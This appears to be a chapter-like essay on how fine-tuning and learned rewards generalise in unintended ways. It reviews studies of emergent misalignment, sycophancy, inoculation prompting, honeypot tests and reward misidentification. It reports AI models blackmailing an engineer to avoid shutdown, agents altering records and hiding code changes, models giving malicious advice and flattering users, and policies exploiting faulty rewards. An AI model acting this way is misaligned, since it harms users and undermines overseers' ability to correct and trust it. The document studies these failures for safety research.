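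Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. None of the sets of correct answers produced broad misalignment, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't cause it by itself.

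Developers are unlikely to fine-tune a chatbot deliberately on bad advice, so the effect matters most if it also occurs with less artificial data. The evidence that it does is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses based on the same documents did. This may be because a response in the assistant's own voice gives much more evidence about the assistant than a story about a villain does.

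The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 benign examples.

### Wide effects from harmless data

Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned models on harmless data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these datasets, which used outdated names for birds. A model trained on it answered as though it were living in the 19th century.

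Two explanations fit the bird names. Under the first, $E_1$, the text comes from the 19th century. Under the second, $E_2$, a modern assistant happens to use old names for birds. If $D$ stands for the examples, then

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid D)}{P(E_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid E_1)}{P(D\mid E_2)}\times\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}.$$

When both explanations predict the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, however many examples there are. The outcome then depends on how plausible each explanation was beforehand. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, but pretraining may act as a prior. Old bird names in books usually appear with other signs of the period, and few texts are by modern writers who are old-fashioned only about birds. A developer who wanted the narrow habit would have to add examples that distinguish the two explanations, such as a question about the current year with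 a modern answer.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues created a similar ambiguity in mathematics. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In the others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the assistant to confirm it. The data therefore fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user".

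The training improved the model's mathematics but also made it more sycophantic. Azarbal and colleagues measured how often the model confirmed a user's wrong claim about a question it answered correctly when asked directly. After training, it did this more often for greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The increase was larger for other mathematics than for capitals or medicine, so the model did not learn to agree with the user equally on every topic.

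Even harmless data can lead to malicious answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about taste in art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, while a control set with popular preferences caused none. The unpopular answers could come from an assistant with strange tastes or from one that is generally at odds with people, and the model moved partly towards being the second kind.

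Ye and colleagues tested whether such datasets are rare accidents. They ran automated searches for sets of about 150 examples that looked like ordinary training data but caused one of eight behaviours, including the 19th-century persona, resistance to shutdown and signs of distress. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the behaviour above its base rate when a stronger language model judged the responses. One of these sets contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

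Ye and colleagues ran the searches on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. They also asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read samples from some of the datasets and guess the effect. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and naming any one of them counted as correct.

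Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets, so their collection doesn't show how often an ordinary dataset has such an effect. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But the problem has occurred in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training its Claude Opus 4.7 model. After releasing the model, Anthropic found that the dataset had made it less honest.

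### Actions with and without reasons

If several explanations fit the same actions, demonstrations that also give the reason for an action should leave less room for error. The most detailed evidence on this comes from an Anthropic project to fix a problem reported in the company's *Agentic misalignment*. That paper described tests in which a model acting as an agent could achieve its goal only by doing harm. In one fictional scenario, the agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes blackmailed him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials.

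In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from a related model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Their main measure was its average rate of misconduct across three kinds of honeypot, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives this rate after SFT on different sets of examples.

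| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

For the first set, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They collected the model's responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that the model had resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts, which all showed the right action, lowered the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent.

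For the next set, they added an instruction while generating the responses and removed it before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model still refused in the resulting responses, but it explained why in more of them. A comparison using 8,000 transcripts from each dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

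In the last set, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The user could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error.

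Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The fall in misbehaviour from 22 to only 15 per cent is poor evidence that actions underdetermine goals. The training scenarios closely resembled the tests, so the narrow rule "refuse in situations like this" and the broad rule "don't harm people to reach a goal" both required a refusal in the tests. Uncertainty about which rule was meant therefore can't easily explain why the model still misbehaved.

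A simpler explanation is that the first set contained little to learn. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, confirms that the transcripts came from the model itself. Suppose the model also misbehaved in 22 per cent of the training scenarios. Removing those transcripts leaves 78 per cent of its usual output, so to fit the data perfectly, the model would only need to make each remaining transcript 1/0.78, or about 1.28, times as likely. That improves the cloning objective by about 0.25 over a whole transcript, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. Responses written under an added instruction differ from the model's usual output in many more places, so imitating them changes the model more.

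Underdetermination should matter most in situations unlike the training scenarios, where the two rules lead to different behaviour. The evidence from such situations is more supportive. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated assessment of a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is what we would expect if a model had learned the narrow rule.

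However, reasons alone don't seem to have solved this. The 85-million-token set also contained ethical reasoning, and the advice set still did better on an older version of the wider assessment. The advice set differed from the honeypot sets in its situations and its responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of variety. Rewriting a response can also change its length, tone and detail. A more direct test would pair the same refusals with different reasons. One group of models would learn to refuse because blackmail is wrong, and another because someone might notice. Researchers could then check whether the second group behaved worse when nobody could find out.

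The reasons in these experiments were explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning. Cloning trains a model to predict such explanations like any other text, so a model could in principle learn to write admirable explanations without being guided by them. The fall in misconduct shows that the training affected what the model did as well as what it wrote, at least in these tests.

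Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mostly from pretraining, which is itself a form of imitation. On their account, earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and didn't cover agents with access to tools, so in that setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude.

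To test this account, the researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This training also consisted of predicting text, without a reward, so imitation may have caused the problem and then partly corrected it.

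According to *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the original evaluation, although the developers used RL and other measures as well as SFT. Anthropic's later case studies of simulated deployments describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, so success on the blackmail tests didn't rule out other misconduct.

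### Naming the unwanted trait

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to put an explanation in the prompt. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction $c$ that asks for the unwanted trait, so training maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid c,x)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The response $y$ and the user's prompt $x$ stay the same. After training, the researchers remove the instruction and test the model without it.

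The first experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in the later test, though it still often wrote in capitals. An instruction to capitalise had the opposite effect, suppressing the capitals but not the Spanish. The same data could therefore teach either trait, depending on which one the training prompt already asked for.

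The result fits the learning-speed argument from *Gradient Starvation*, in which an example pushes on the network with strength $1-p$, where $p is the probability the model already gives to the correct output. Suppose that a model would begin a reply in Spanish with probability 0.01, or 0.95 if the prompt asks for Spanish. A Spanish example pushes with strength 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.05 with it, so training with the instruction does little to change the model's default language. Asking for one trait doesn't make the other more likely, so the model still has to learn the other trait.

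Tan and colleagues next applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unpopular tastes. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented the broad misalignment in all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. To measure broad misalignment, the researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight open questions and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored its alignment below 50 out of 100.

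The instruction has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a more specific prompt about subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. A separate experiment supports the idea that a prompt's effect depends on what it means to the model. The researchers first trained a model to answer in Spanish as "Bob" and in capitals as "Alice". After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a request for capitals.

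Tan and colleagues suggest that the educational requests in the original control experiment worked the same way. In both cases, the prompt gives a reason for the insecure code, so training doesn't have to make the assistant more malicious in general.

Kutasov and colleagues report what looks like the reverse effect. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them. The instruction made good behaviour less likely, so training on the examples shifted the model further towards it.

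Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Tan and colleagues could bring the broad misalignment back with suitable prompts, including one that only described how the model writes code. The method also requires the developer to guess which trait the data might teach, and the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study guessed poorly.

### Trying to keep the lesson narrow

A developer might instead add examples of good behaviour to limit how far an unwanted lesson spreads. Azarbal and colleagues tested this under a realistic restriction, with the added examples making up less than a quarter of the training set and covering only some of the situations where problems might appear.

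They illustrate the difficulty with an artificial task. A small model learned to name the colour of a point from its position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. After the model reached 100 per cent accuracy, they fine-tuned it on nine words for positive emotions, each with 20 points, and swapped the colours in the answers. The examples fitted both "swap the colours for positive emotions" and "swap them for every word". The model learned the swap, and its accuracy in the other categories fell to zero.

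Adding 20 examples with a single food word taught the model the right colours for that word but not for other foods. Using five words from one category improved accuracy in other categories too. Words for negative emotions were hardest to protect, presumably because they are most similar to the words whose colours had changed.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep the harm within medicine. Mixing these examples into the training data without extra weight slightly reduced the model's alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved general alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task.

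A penalty on changes to the model worked better. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary cloning loss on the medical data and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their original values on the 300 prompts. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mixing rewards the model for reproducing one recorded answer to each prompt, whereas the penalty preserves its probabilities for every possible next word, and so uses the same prompts more fully. It still didn't remove the conflict between learning the task and limiting its side effects.

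In the mathematics experiment, the added examples showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. The same penalty again looked promising, but the best result came from removing the part of each training update that would have affected performance on those corrections. Results varied widely across six training runs. The relevance of the added data also mattered, since only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic.

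### Goal, persona or habit?

These experiments show that SFT can give a model a broad disposition that nobody intended, but not whether that disposition is a goal. One condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal failure is that the model could still do the intended task. Emergent misalignment meets this condition, since 200 benign examples were enough to restore good answers.

It is less clear that the model was pursuing a different goal. A model whose goal was to harm people would have little reason to reveal it by recommending a bank robbery, because the user would stop trusting it. Such a model should also misbehave fairly consistently, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misconduct after narrow fine-tuning was broad and uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before that fine-tuning partly predicted which questions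 would produce worse answers. This suggests that associations the model already had determine much of the pattern.

"Persona" describes these answers better, because they resemble what a villain in a story might say. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened single features of this kind in four open models, the misalignment rate rose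 to as much as 62 per cent.

A switch from one persona to another may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters, which would make the problem partly a capability failure. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that traits also differ in how they spread. An unsafe persona spread more strongly to other subjects when fine-tuning changed the network's earlier layers, while the spread of sycophancy hardly depended on which layers it changed.

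Other unintended effects of SFT are plainly habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data. About 250 examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. These examples were consistent with both "reject false claims" and "reject questions of this form". Tülu 3 later denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the model was retrained with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that accepted true claims, it rejected true claims less often and still rejected more than 90 per cent of false ones.

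Formal vocabulary had a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses were in one set of programming examples. Tülu 3 sometimes answered elaborately worded questions with unwanted code. The wording is a spurious feature, like the brake light. Saying that the model wants to write code would explain nothing more, because the wording already predicts when it does so.

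The boundary between a persona and a habit isn't sharp, because both can depend on context. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs, with a special marker only in the requests for insecure ones. The model later gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers when it was absent. A stable goal would not normally depend on whether a prompt contains a few particular characters.

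In the blackmail tests, models come closest to pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. In one transcript, the model reasons that its purpose is to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that the engineer's affair gives it leverage. But the goal came from the scenario's instructions, so the fault lay in the means the model chose. A temporary persona can be dangerous for the same reason. An agent with email access that plays a ruthless character can skilfully pursue that character's aims for as long as it plays the part.

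## Does learning a reward from preferences avoid the problem?

SFT trains a model on good responses without specifying what made them good. Reward modelling gives the policy more direct feedback, a score based on what people prefer. But that score comes from a network that is also trained on recorded examples and can also rely on spurious features.

### The case for learning a reward

A reward describes the result people want, while a cloned policy stores the actions that produced it under the demonstrator's conditions. Suppose a robot arm has learned by imitation to put cups on a shelf, and a technician fits a motor that turns twice as far for the same command. The copied commands now overshoot, but a reward for having the cup on the shelf is still correct, and RL can use it to find new commands.

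*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument for inverse reinforcement learning, citing Abbeel and Ng (2004). A reward that captures what the demonstrator intended can guide a policy in situations the demonstrator never visited. This only helps if the policy can train on the reward after the situation changes. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward throughout training and still ran past the coin, because it was not trained further after the coin was moved.

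Comparisons also include bad behaviour, which a competent demonstrator doesn't show, and this rules out some wrong reward functions. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, because no behaviour could have earned more. A single comparison that ranks one run above another rules out the zero reward.

RL trains the policy on situations it reaches itself, which discourages it from copying its own last action. This works only if the learned reward scores the policy's attempts correctly, including attempts unlike any that people compared.

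### How comparisons determine a reward

Researchers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers run $B$ to run $A$ is

$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{\exp r(\tau_B)}{\exp r(\tau_A)+\exp r(\tau_B)}.$$

The probability of choosing $B$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 if the rewards are equal, 0.73 if $B$'s reward is one point higher, and 0.95 if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the reward network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

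This is supervised learning, with a person's choice in place of a demonstrator's action, so spurious features can improve the fit here too.

In an invented example, people compare answers to factual questions and care only about how many correct points each one makes. Every answer they see happens to use 100 words per correct point. The table shows the scores under three possible rewards: the number of correct points, the number of words divided by 100, and the average of the two.

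| Answer | Correct points | Words | Correctness reward | Length reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training | 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New, short and correct | 4 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| New, long and mostly wrong | 1 | 900 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The three rewards fit every training comparison equally well. Each, for example, gives the 400-word answer an 88 per cent chance of beating the 200-word one. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. If the developer penalises large weights, as is common, training will favour the average, because it splits the weight evenly between the two features. That reward gives the higher score to the long, mostly wrong answer, and a policy could keep raising its score by adding words.

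One comparison between the two new answers would expose the problem. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on whether someone happens to compare behaviours in which the features do not occur together.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. For three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, they trained an agent by RL and saved a copy every five training steps. They recorded one run from each copy and kept only some of the worst runs (for HalfCheetah, the worst 9, 12 or 24). They ranked these runs by the simulator's true reward and gave T-REX the order but not the reward values.

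Brown and colleagues then trained a set of five networks to learn a reward from 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and used RL to train a new policy to increase that reward. They report that, across these tasks and several Atari games, the resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration and also outperformed leading imitation methods.

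This is an advantage over cloning, which at best reproduces the demonstrator. But in the comparison, the cloned policy learned from the best demonstration alone, while T-REX also had the worse runs and their ranking. The researchers also gave the RL agent the simulator's standard penalty for using its joints too forcefully. That penalty alone didn't make the bodies move forward, so the learned reward was still necessary.

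The experiment wasn't designed to test for spurious features either. T-REX did well because it extended a trend. Runs that covered more ground ranked higher, and the learned reward kept rising for runs that went further than any demonstration. The trend does continue in these tasks, since the aim is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. A reward learned the same way would fail if the trend reversed beyond the data.

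### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports such failures in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded 324 runs in which the expert took random actions between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, which gave a mixture of good and bad behaviour. They paired every run with every other, making 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better run in each, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward network could observe everything the true reward depended on. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then used it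 to train a policy by RL for a million steps.

| Task | Reward's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A policy trained on a learned reward can fail because the reward is wrong or because RL didn't manage to raise it. To tell which had happened, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both that policy and one trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true one, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129. In the other two tasks, the worse policy also scored higher on the learned reward. RL had therefore succeeded in raising the learned reward, and the fault lay in the reward.

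The Feeding error is easy to describe. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres, with negative values for positions behind it. Leaving out the other parts of the reward, such as those for spilled food, the true and learned rewards behave roughly like

$$r_{\text{true}}=-|d|,\qquad r_{\text{learned}}=-d.$$

The true and learned rewards agree when the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, 5 centimetres in front of it, and at the mouth. But if the spoon moves 20 centimetres past the mouth, the true reward falls to −20 while the learned one rises to 20. Few of the training runs went behind the person's head, so the two rewards agreed on almost all the comparisons. The trained robot brought the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

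This is the same kind of extrapolation that helped T-REX. Getting closer to the mouth was always better in the data, and the learned reward kept rising past the point where getting closer became worse. The true reward also uses distance to the mouth, but the network learned the wrong relationship between that distance and the reward. This is why removing irrelevant features didn't help much in Feeding.

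In Reacher, the error did involve an irrelevant feature. The arm's speed of rotation has no direct effect on the true reward, but in the training runs it was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the reward network gave it a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it so fast that this small weight produced a large predicted reward. The policy performed much better when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reward network's input, and worse the more of those features they left in.

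### Why optimisation finds the errors

A test accuracy of 97 per cent measures how well a reward ranks the kinds of run in the test set. RL searches for the behaviour with the highest score, which may be unlike any of those runs. Suppose a learned reward ranks 99 of 100 possible behaviours correctly against each other but places one bad behaviour above them all. Only 2 per cent of random pairs include the bad behaviour, so the reward ranks at least 98 per cent of pairs correctly, yet an optimiser that can try all 100 behaviours will choose the bad one.

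If the learned reward underrates a good behaviour, the policy may still learn another good one. Overrating a behaviour matters more, because training pushes the policy towards it. Training itself therefore causes the distribution shift, even if the robot, the person and the spoon stay the same. Tien and colleagues confirmed that policies trained on the faulty rewards reached situations very different from those in the comparisons.

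A larger reward network can make this worse. One test measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the kinds of situation in the comparisons (0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller network), but further from it on the situations that the policies reached during RL (0.707, against 0.598).

More comparisons helped much more in some tasks than in others. The success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013. In HalfCheetah, the reward learned from 780 pairs scored a poor policy above the expert. The reward learned from 52,326 pairs ranked them correctly, and the remaining poor performance came from RL. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the task, in which the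 true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. This is consistent with T-REX's success with the same simulated body.

When the researchers simulated people who sometimes chose the worse run, the mistakes affected less than 3 per cent of the labels. The learned reward's test accuracy remained at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. A developer who selected rewards by test accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one, as with the cloned policies in Pong.

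Itch Scratching was hard for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all this information but didn't learn to combine it. When the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. This agrees with research on image classifiers, where networks relied more on features that were easy to extract.

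Another experiment shows that learning a reward can require more information than learning to act. Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward network in the Feeding task. Policies trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same limited view, succeeded in 99 per cent, so it could act well without observing the food. Cloning might do better here than learning a reward, because it only has to predict the actions. With full information, policies trained on the learned reward in this experiment succeeded in 97.3 per cent of trials, well above the 60.3 per cent in the main comparison, so the failure in Feeding depended heavily on the details of the set-up.

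One precaution is to penalise the policy for straying from the behaviour in the comparisons. Tien and colleagues tried this with a penalty estimated by another network, and performance got worse because the agent exploited the penalty too. Developers of language models often penalise differences from the starting model instead. They can calculate that penalty directly from the two models' word probabilities, so there are no estimation errors for the policy to exploit, but this doesn't correct the reward.

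### Length, flattery and tone

Reward models for language have similar faults. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models trained on human preferences favoured long answers regardless of quality, agreed with users' beliefs, or overused numbered lists. Such features often accompany good answers, since a thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one and the beliefs people state are often true.

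*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much particular features contribute to a reward model's scores. It studied two versions of an open reward model from OpenAssistant. For the later version, the developers added Anthropic's public dataset to the earlier version's training data. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of conversations, and people had chosen the more helpful or harmless conversation in each pair. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each conversation for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The paper calls the other 17, which include eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler" features. Revel and colleagues then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

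Training on Anthropic's dataset raised the contribution of harmlessness to the reward from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This moved the reward towards its intended target, but eloquence still added about two-fifths as much as harmlessness. These figures are statistical associations based on another model's labels, and eloquence may partly stand in for some aspect of quality that the labels missed.

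In 26 per cent of pairs, the later reward model still gave the higher score to the conversation that people had rejected. Not all of these disagreements are errors by the reward model, and many may come from noisy human choices. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34 per cent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model scored the rejected conversation higher, compared with 86 per cent where both scored the chosen one higher. The two conversations in many pairs were also hard to tell apart.

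Rewriting the text gives more direct evidence of what the reward model responds to, because it deliberately changes the style while keeping the meaning about the same. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1 per cent of the pairs and looked at cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three percentage points, to 71 per cent. Tone had a small effect of its own. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected text rose by 13 per cent.

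### When more comparisons don't help

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities, using

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to it. DPO therefore keeps the benefit of seeing rejected answers. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of responses, however, so it loses the benefit of practice.

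Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that DPO will generally give weight to spurious features even with unlimited data. This can happen because the preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average, or because the feature is correlated with one that matters.

The word "generally" matters because the two effects can cancel. In an invented example, people compare 1,000 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is more accurate, and in 800 pairs it is also longer. If people judge by accuracy alone and choose the more accurate answer 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting reward gives accuracy a weight of 1.39 and length zero. Winning answers are longer on average, but length adds nothing to what accuracy predicts.

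Now suppose people slightly favour longer answers. They choose the more accurate answer in 675 of the 800 pairs where that answer is longer, but in only 125 of the 200 where it is shorter. The best-fitting weights become 1.10 for accuracy and 0.59 for length. A million pairs with the same proportions would give the same weights. Length would also gain weight if people were unbiased but the reward model could estimate accuracy only roughly. The brake light was useful to the cloned driver for the same reason.

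How developers build a dataset can add further spurious features. One cheap method takes every preferred answer from a stronger language model and every rejected answer from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that training on answers from a single such pair made the trained model better at separating preferred from rejected answers, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. It attributes this to systematic differences between the two models other than quality. For recommendation systems, *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that DPO keeps increasing the weight of an irrelevant feature that is more common among preferred items.

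### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and trains as usual. If $m$ is the difference between the two rewards, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right],\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which is lowest when $m=0$. Since the responses differ only in spurious features, the model can reduce this loss only by giving those features less weight.

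If the invented example also included 500 ties, each between two equally accurate answers of different lengths, the weight on length would fall from 0.59 to 0.30 and the weight on accuracy would rise from 1.10 to 1.23. Some bias would remain because the original comparisons still favour length.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that had to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and other irrelevant details correlated with quality in the training data. The table gives the share of correct choices when that correlation continued, disappeared or reversed.

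| Training data | Correlation continues | Correlation disappears | Correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With ties added | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

In a separate test with a small network and artificial features, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25 per cent no matter how many ordinary comparisons were added. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent.

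Some ties help more than others. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose the ties whose two responses the model rewards most unequally. In another version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 chosen at random. They also trained a model to prefer safe answers, using data with added emojis that usually accompanied the safe ones. When the emojis accompanied unsafe answers instead, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

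The researchers planted the correlations in these experiments, so they knew which details were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. With ordinary answers, someone has to decide that two responses are equally good, and the features that bias preferences could bias that judgement too. If judges give long answers too much credit, they may treat a long, weaker answer as equal to a short, better one. If the model had correctly given the shorter answer the higher reward, training on that tie would reduce the weight on quality and increase the weight on length. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties.

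Other recent remedies also alter the comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* describes two methods from 2025 that are similar to using ties. One, called RRM, adds neutral pairs to the reward model's training data. The other treats length bias as a causal problem and adds pairs that show what would happen if the length were different. Both keep many of the added pairs, so training takes more computation. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style between preferred and rejected answers. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and factual accuracy, but the method limits that effect by restricting how far training can change the model.

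### Where the confusion goes

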